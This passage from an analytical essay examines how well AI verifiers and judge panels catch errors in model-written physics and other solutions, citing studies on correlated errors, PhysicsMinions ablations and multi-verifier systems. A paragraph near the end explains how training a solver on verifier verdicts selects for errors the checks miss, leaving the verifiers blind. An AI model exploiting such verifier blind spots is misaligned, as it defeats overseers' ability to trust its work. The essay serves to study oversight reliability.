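Dividing the actual number by the predicted one gives an index, which is 0.75 for the pair and 1.25 for the two general runs. About 70 wrong candidates would usually be enough to see a difference as large as 140 against 187, as long as the different kinds of wrong candidate appear in realistic proportions. A set with equal numbers of each kind would give a different index.

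Complementary verifiers still reject some correct answers. PhysicsMinions requires a candidate to pass both verifiers in two consecutive rounds. If every check errs independently, a correct candidate passes all four checks with probability 0.95⁴, so about 326 of the 400 get through. Only about 34 wrong candidates also pass, and precision rises to 90%. The solver revises the other 74 correct candidates, so they aren't necessarily lost, but each revision could introduce an error. If both verifiers instead repeat their first-round verdicts, the second round rejects nothing and precision stays at 72.1%.

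### Programs that fail together

The example assumes that the verifiers' misses are independent within each kind of error. If the misses instead overlap as much as the catch rates allow, the general verifier misses every subject error that the domain verifier misses, and the domain verifier misses every reasoning error that the general verifier misses. Then 40 subject errors and 120 reasoning errors get through, and precision falls from 72.1% to 69.3%. Overlap does limited damage here because the verifiers have such different strengths. It matters much more for verifiers with similar strengths, and several lines of evidence suggest that overlap is common.

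Software engineers ran into the problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. The majority result is very reliable if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

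Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On each of two tests, eight programs failed.

The students weren't supposed to discuss their work, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. In one of these faults, programs decided whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but missed the case of 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that common faults may be the most likely to survive testing, because compilers and tests catch the idiosyncratic ones.

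In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of entry test. Out of a million inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429, compared with 115 expected. Many of the shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

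Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote among three failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. With independent failures, the average trio would have failed less than once. So adding a second or third system can be worthwhile even when the usual reliability calculation, which assumes independence, is wrong by a factor of hundreds.

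### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share errors in a similar way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard with four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

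Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. Some of this agreement may come from the test itself. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that the key marks wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, which marked another model's answer correct if it matched their own. A judge accepted any wrong answer that it shared, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

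A measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy, since two models that are right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they're independent, both are right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they should agree on 65.3%. If they really agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just its top choice.)

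Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. These models are all old now, so the size of the effect may have changed. But if the trend has continued, picking the strongest model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check.

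### Panels of judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the survey formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was no better than the best single judge.

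Hard items could explain some of this, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall. The correct answers are debatable, though, because each is the majority vote of 100 people, who were often divided. The models may simply have shared a looser standard for contradiction, since they chose that label too often.

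*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a slightly less pessimistic estimate, that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two versions of a judge that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. That supports using a different model for the second check, although the errors of different models are still far from independent.

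Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and finds that their errors are correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could be the cause, or all the judges could be reading the rubrics too literally and missing unstated marking conventions.

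Zhou and Lin (2026) ran the closest match to the test described here in *JuryProbe*. They planted errors in factual claims and divided the observed number of joint misses by the number expected from independent judges. The same index was 0.75 for the invented pair. For three small models judging claims with altered numbers, it was 3.13. For claims with swapped names, it was 18.13, although all three models accepted only 3.1% of those claims, compared with 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers. The index can therefore be high even when joint misses are rare, if each judge misses few errors on its own. Both figures exclude claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, also failed to reject, so the errors were at least detectable.

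Giving the three judge models a trusted reference text worked much better than relying on their agreement. With the reference, the judges never unanimously accepted a claim with an altered number or a swapped name. In a test on 190 false scientific claims, they unanimously accepted ten without references and none when given published abstracts, which had not been written with the claims in mind.

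However, a majority of judges accepted 14% of 300 self-contradictory claims when given a reference text, but only about 1% without one. This is partly because judges without references were stricter overall, and also rejected nearly half of the true claims. Even so, judging with and without a reference looks like a small version of combining a domain verifier with a general one. A judge that compares a claim with outside facts can overlook a contradiction inside the claim, and requiring approval both with and without the reference kept false acceptances at about 1%.

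None of these studies gave one judge a specialist's checklist and another a generalist's, so they mostly show how much overlap to expect from judges doing the same job. A domain verifier that uses the same model and information as the general verifier could overlap with it to a similar degree, but one given a list of formulas and the conditions under which they hold would add information the general verifier lacks.

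### High catch rates and false alarms

The best verifiers now catch nearly all planted errors in some tests. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report one such result in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Their project had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, too many to check by hand. To test whether AI could check them, they classified research errors in a scheme called CRED and built a benchmark around it.

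The main measure is recall, the share of errors that a verifier detects. In early 2025 the first reasoning models had a recall of about 30%. By February 2026 the best models caught about five in six errors, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper has more than one, which matters for physics solutions like the one to the champagne problem, where each verifier found a different fault. The benchmark also covers only errors that fit its classification, so missing any other kind of error doesn't lower the score.

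High recall is also less useful if a verifier reports many nonexistent errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore measure precision, by which they mean the share of reported errors that are real, not the share of accepted work that is correct. Suppose a verifier checks 100 papers with one error each, finds 99 of the errors and also reports three nonexistent errors per paper. Its recall is 99%, but only 99 of its 399 reports (about 25%) are correct. A solver that acted on every report would make about three needless changes for each useful one.

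The 99% recall and the precision result come from different models. An expert judged whether the reported errors were real, but the reports came from Codex 5.5 at high effort, an earlier model that had the best recall when the precision test began. A newer model could have gained recall by reporting more faults of every kind, so its precision needs its own test. The verifiers' confidence scores can't replace that test, because they were too unreliable to show which papers could go without human review.

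### When to measure again

With progress that fast, measurements of a verifier go out of date within months. They can also go out of date when only the solver changes, because the verifier's results depend on the solver.

A new solver may make a different mix of errors. In the worked example, a third of the wrong candidates had subject errors, but only about an eighth of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Reproduce physics problems were conceptual. At that share, 600 wrong candidates would include 75 with subject errors and 525 with reasoning errors. With the same catch rates as before, the results are quite different.

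| Arrangement | Precision with 200 subject and 400 reasoning errors | Precision with 75 subject and 525 reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| General verifier alone | 57.6% | 63.6% |
| Domain and general verifiers | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| General verifier twice, independent errors | 68.8% | 79.1% |

The domain verifier now adds 6.5 points instead of 14.5, although neither verifier has changed. A second general run would add considerably more than the domain verifier if its errors are independent. If the catch rates for each kind of error still held, the tester could update the forecast just by counting the new solver's errors of each kind.

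They may not hold, though, because a stronger solver's mistakes within each kind are often harder to spot. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each combination of model and judge, using answers known to be right or wrong.

Zhou and Lin show that an old measurement can mislead badly. Their panel looked safe when the false claims contradicted themselves, but its acceptance rate for false claims rose to 43% when these were replaced by claims with altered numbers. A new test on labelled claims raised an alarm in 9 of 10 trials once a tenth of the false claims had altered numbers, but in only 3 of 10 with swapped names. A small change in the mix of false claims can therefore go unnoticed even with regular testing.

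Training a solver on the verifiers' verdicts is riskier still, because it selects for errors that the verifiers miss. In an extreme version of the worked example, the solver learns to avoid every error that either verifier catches but keeps making the 140 that both accept. Training has improved the solver, and 860 of 1,000 candidates are now correct. But the verifiers, which used to stop 460 of 600 wrong candidates, no longer stop any. They still reject about 10% of the correct ones, so 84.7% of accepted candidates are correct, slightly less than the 86% without any check.

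The old test set would not reveal this, because the verifiers would score as well on it as before. Detecting the change requires fresh solutions from the trained solver and a judge that was not used in the training, preferably a person who knows the subject. Rerunning the old set at the same time is still useful. If the verifiers catch as many of the old errors as before but a smaller share of the new ones, the solver's errors have changed, and the new errors show what to add to the checklists.

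## How much the second verifier adds in experiments

Yu and colleagues tested PhysicsMinions on the theory papers of seven recent physics olympiads. They used four base models, gave each exam three times and averaged the scores. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the solutions using the official marking schemes.

Scores improved for all 28 combinations of model and exam, and most models won more gold medals. A gold medal here means a score above the gold-medal cutoff for human contestants. The table shows the medals and the scores on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO).

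| Base model | IPhO, model alone | IPhO, with PhysicsMinions | Golds in seven exams, model alone | Golds in seven exams, with PhysicsMinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 20.2 | 21.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Intern-S1 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 2 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 12.0 | 20.9 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | 9.9 | 12.4 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the whole system works. Better reading of diagrams can't explain all of the improvement, because the models also improved by 10 to 19 percentage points on questions without figures. But the system also has the solver reread its work, revise it and sometimes start again, so these scores don't show what either verifier contributes.

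### Removing one verifier

To measure each verifier's effect, Yu and colleagues ran Intern-S1 on IPhO with each verifier alone and with both. The maximum score was 29.4, and the gold medal threshold was 19.7.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Intern-S1 alone | 15.9 |
| System with only the Physics-Verifier | 19.1 |
| System with only the General-Verifier | 19.3 |
| System with both | 20.8 |

They conclude that the verifiers complement each other, since the Physics-Verifier checks only physics and the General-Verifier lacks specialist rigour. This is reasonable, because the two checklists cover mostly different faults, and in the champagne problem each verifier flagged something different. The pair beat either verifier alone, as it should if both work as intended.

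We can't tell from the scores how much the verifiers overlap. Compared with Intern-S1 alone, the version with the Physics-Verifier gained 3.2 points, the version with the General-Verifier gained 3.4, and the version with both gained 4.9. The combined gain could be smaller than the 6.6-point sum of the separate gains because the verifiers overlap, or because that sum counts other improvements twice. All three versions presumably also had the diagram descriptions and the solver's rereading.

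The results don't include the same system with neither verifier. If that system scored 17.6, the verifiers would add 1.5 and 1.7 points on their own and 3.2 points together, which is exactly the sum. A lower score would mean that their benefits overlap, and a higher score would mean that each verifier makes the other more useful.

Using both verifiers added 1.5 points over the better single verifier, or about 5% of the available marks. One question can account for much of that gain. On the champagne question, Intern-S1 scored 0.9 points more with the full system than without it.

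The result also may not hold for other models or exams. On IPhO, the whole system added only 1.3 points for Gemini, compared with 4.9 for Intern-S1. On PanPhO, a regional exam marked out of 100, Gemini gained more than Intern-S1, 13.2 points compared with 5.7. Yu and colleagues had all seven exams available but reported this ablation on only one.

### Could the difference be chance?

Yu and colleagues give no error bars, but *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the variation between runs on the same exam. Its system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, can call one tool to read images and another to review answers. Human experts graded five runs of each version, and the standard deviation of the total score ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 points across versions.

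Intern-S1 seems to vary by a similar amount. When Yu and colleagues took the best of three runs, its score was 16.6, or 0.7 above its average. The best of three normally distributed scores is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which suggests that Intern-S1's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8.

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of

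0.8 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.65.

A 95% confidence interval for the second verifier's contribution is then about 0.2 to 2.8 points. The interval would include zero if the standard deviation were 1.1. Five to ten runs of each version would probably be enough to detect a real difference of 1.5 points on this exam.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how much a single reviewer adds. Their full system scored 23.5, compared with 22.4 without the review tool. The tool checks for physically meaningless results as well as faulty steps, so it does some of the work of both verifiers in PhysicsMinions. The experiment tests the effect of a first reviewer rather than a second, but it shows that even the first may add only about a point when the solver is strong.

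### The number of required passes

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of consecutive clean rounds that a solution needs. On the same exam with the same model, the scores for one to five rounds were 18.4, 20.8, 18.6, 18.8 and 18.9. They then made two rounds the default.

The number of rounds matters at least as much as the second verifier. Going from two rounds to three lowered the score by 2.2 points, while removing a verifier lowered it by 1.5 or 1.7, depending on which one was removed. At every number of rounds tested other than two, the pair scored lower than either verifier did alone in the ablation.

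Choosing the best of five settings also favours the pair. Yu and colleagues don't report a similar search for the versions with one verifier, which might have done better with a different number of rounds. The other six exams are a fairer test of the whole system because they played no reported part in choosing the setting, but the paper has no ablation of the verifiers on them.

All of these comparisons use the same score of 20.8. If the three runs that produced it happened to score a point too high, the second verifier's apparent gain would fall from 1.5 points to 0.5, and the advantage of two rounds would shrink too. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole peak, though, because the other four settings scored within half a point of one another, and the gap of about two points between them and the peak is large compared with the noise estimated above.

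Yu and colleagues suggest that requiring more passes may cause overthinking, where further revision makes a good solution worse. The five-round limit is another possible cause, which they didn't test. Suppose each round has an 80% chance of being clean. The system would then accept a solution within five rounds 94% of the time if it required two clean rounds in a row, 72% for three, 49% for four and 33% for five. At the higher settings, it would often run out of rounds and return a solution it hadn't accepted.

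Neither explanation fits the scores perfectly. Both suggest that the score should fall further when the number of required rounds increases from three to five, but it rose slightly, from 18.6 to 18.9. Recording how often the system reached the limit, or raising the limit, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The setting also affects when the solver starts over. In the pseudocode, if one clean round is required, the solver discards its solution after one failure, so it never uses the bug report to revise it. Revision can help only at a setting of two or more, which may explain part of the jump from 18.4 to 20.8.

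### The missing repeat of the general verifier

The ablation doesn't include a version that runs the general verifier twice in each round, so the extra 1.5 points could come from the physics checklist or simply from running another check.

The published scores allow one rough comparison between adding a second verifier and repeating the general check. When the pair required one round, a solution had to pass two checks, one from each verifier. With the General-Verifier alone, a solution also had to pass two checks if the run used the default of two rounds. The pair scored 18.4 and the General-Verifier alone scored 19.3. This favours repeating the general check, but the comparison isn't fair because the pair's solver had to start again after every failure.

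Yu and colleagues also did not match the versions for compute. A second verifier uses tokens, and each additional rejection gives the solver another attempt. A fair test would give every version the same token budget and let the General-Verifier use its share for repeated checks or additional revisions.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Yu and colleagues also compared the full system with simpler ways of using the same model. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer three times, scored 18.6 on IPhO. The best of three attempts scored 16.6, even though the exam scores determined which attempt was best, and a real system couldn't choose that well.

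PhysicsMinions beat Self-Refine on all seven exams, including by 9.7 points out of 100 on one mechanics contest. Self-Refine, which relies on unstructured self-criticism, scored below the unaided model on two exams. These results support giving the verifier a checklist and having it report specific faults.

On IPhO, however, the advantage over Self-Refine may come from reading diagrams. When Yu and colleagues gave the solver raw images instead of text descriptions, PhysicsMinions with both verifiers scored 18.6, the same as Self-Refine. The diagram descriptions added 2.2 points, more than the second verifier did.

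### Different verifiers against repeated checks

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, ran the kind of control that PhysicsMinions lacks. They made 20 verifiers from two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, by varying what each one checked (such as mathematical errors, facts or unit conversions) and how. A solver wrote 16 candidate answers to each question, and the system chose the one that the most verifiers approved.

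Each test compared a group of verifiers, selected for working well on separate practice questions, with the best single verifier in that group. The single verifier ran as many times as there were verifiers in the group, so both versions used the same number of checks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

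| Solver | MMLU-Pro, different verifiers | MMLU-Pro, one repeated | GPQA, different verifiers | GPQA, one repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.7 | 66.3 | 42 | 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3 | 71.0 | 49 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0 | 64.7 | 50 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.0 | 59 | 58 |

Using different verifiers did better than repeating the same one in seven of the eight comparisons, but the average advantage was only 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA. The GPQA test had just 100 questions, and its results ranged from a gain of eight points to a loss of six. The evidence somewhat favors using different verifiers, but the benefit looks small.

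This experiment separates the effect of varied verifiers from the effect of more checks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a domain-specific verifier, because the verifiers in a group could also differ in model and method. The models are also old, and the system chose among finished candidates instead of revising them.

In one example of the weakness of voting, five verifiers checked a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Three found the mistake, but the one assigned to unit conversions approved the solution because the problem had no units, and its approval still counted in the solution's favour.

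In the eight comparisons that Lifshitz and colleagues report, using all 20 verifiers never beat using the selected group, and it usually did slightly worse.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) found a much larger benefit from combining verifiers, but only when the better verifiers were given more weight. Its system, Weaver, used 33 models that judge or score answers to choose among 100 candidates from Llama 3.3 70B. Weaver averaged 87.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for the scoring model that ranked highest on a standard leaderboard.

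A simple average of the ten highest-ranked scoring models reached only 69.1%. On two of the four benchmarks, it did worse than submitting the first candidate without any verifier. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy, mostly from how the verifiers agree with one another, and needs correct labels for only about 1% of the data.

When Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers one at a time, starting with the most accurate, the result improved by up to 8.5% over the best verifier alone. Each addition helped less than the last, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. Adding verifiers also worked better than collecting more scores from the same ones.

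Weaver gives some evidence that adding a second verifier can help more than running the first one again. But all of its verifiers were general, so its results can't show whether one of them should specialise in physics. They also give a reason for caution about requiring two approvals, because under that rule a poor verifier can veto a solution just as a good one can.

### Adding domain rules to one verifier

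The most direct evidence for the value of domain knowledge comes from outside physics. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a program to verify each task in a set. Their system gives the agent a description of the evidence the program will receive, a library of domain rules, and nine general principles for writing a good verifier. They removed each of the three in turn.

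The main test used customer-service conversations about airlines and banking. The verifier judged whether an AI agent had handled the customer's request correctly, and Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's official verifier. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They counted a missing verdict as wrong.

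| Version | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three kinds of help | 0.787 |
| Without the description of the evidence | 0.726 |
| Without the domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the general principles | 0.250 |
| With none of the three | 0.563 |

Removing the domain rules lowered agreement by 0.315. Each version ran only once, but when two configurations of a related system were run more than once, agreement changed by 0.040 and 0.083 between runs. The drop is therefore probably much too large to be due to chance.

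Domain knowledge can prevent false rejections as well as catch errors, as one airline task shows. A customer with silver membership books the cheapest fare and wants to use her full free baggage allowance. Without the extra help, the coding agent Claude Code wrote a verifier that allowed no free bags on this fare, so it rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the help, Claude Code found a rule linking the allowance to membership, and its verifier accepted the booking.

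The general principles mattered even more. With only the rules, the verifiers made more checks and rejected more correct work, and agreement fell well below its level with neither rules nor principles. With only the principles, agreement also fell below that level, but by little more than the variation between runs. This is stronger evidence than the PhysicsMinions ablation that subject knowledge and general discipline can depend on each other.

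Removing the rules made no difference on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because they were never active there. The system uses its rule library only when the verifier is given the agent's actions and messages, and on this benchmark it is given only the final code. The result therefore isn't evidence that coding needs no domain knowledge.

Veritas measures how much domain rules add to a single verifier, but it doesn't test whether a separate domain verifier would work better than adding the same rules to a general one. The test also favoured the rules, because those for airlines and banking came from other material in the same benchmark. The Physics-Verifier has no such library of rules.

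### Reviewers for physics solutions

*PhysicsEval* (Siddique, Alam et al., 2025) compared one reviewer with several on 1,962 textbook physics problems. Six models each solved the problems and then revised their answers under different review setups. In one, the solver reviewed its own answer. In another, a single outside model listed possible mistakes. In the largest, three smaller models listed mistakes and a fourth removed objections that seemed false or irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results out of 100 against reference solutions.

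| Problems | No review | Self-review | One reviewer | Three reviewers and a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Hard | 66.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 68.2 |

The larger group added an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points over the single reviewer, but results varied widely. On hard problems, three of the six solvers did better with the larger group than with no review, and three did worse.

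Siddique and colleagues tested for statistical significance with only one solver, o4-mini. The single reviewer made no overall difference (p = 0.996), while the larger group raised the score by about one point (p = 0.0405). But they ran 14 such tests, and the larger group's gain would not be significant after a standard correction for that number. Only the loss of clarity with the single reviewer would remain significant. They also compared each version only with no review, and did not compare the single reviewer with the larger group.

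This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding a second verifier, because the single reviewer was a different model from the three in the larger group, and only the larger group had a separate filter for false objections. All three reviewers in that group used the same scoring criteria, which covered both formulas and logic, so none was a specialist.

Larger gains come from Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), a system with nine roles, including a planner, a researcher, a programmer and several kinds of reviewer. On CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 8.6% to 15.7%, Kimi K2.6's from 8.0% to 21.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 17.7% to 31.4%, slightly above the leaderboard's best at the time.

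These scores measure the whole system, because Hugging Face didn't test it with a reviewer removed. Kimi's improvement also has a likely cause unrelated to the reviews. When Hugging Face ran Kimi alone, 56 of the 70 attempts reached the output limit before giving an answer. Dividing the work into many calls mostly avoided that problem.

The run with Gemini 3.1 Pro gives some indication of what a second check finds. A reviewer examines each claim, and a senior critic later looks for contradictions and other problems among the approved results. The critic raised 234 objections across the 70 problems, and about 35 of them targeted a result that had already passed review. A third agent, the adjudicator, upheld about 60% of those 35, or roughly 21.

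That is about one overturned result for every three or four problems, so the second check regularly changed results. But the adjudicator ran on the same model, and the benchmark's answers are private, so nobody has shown how many of the overturned results were wrong.

The critic could also be mistaken. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash on a public practice problem, the critic rejected a correct probability formula because it calculated a value of about 6.78. The adjudicator put the same number into the formula, got about 0.25 and dismissed the objection.
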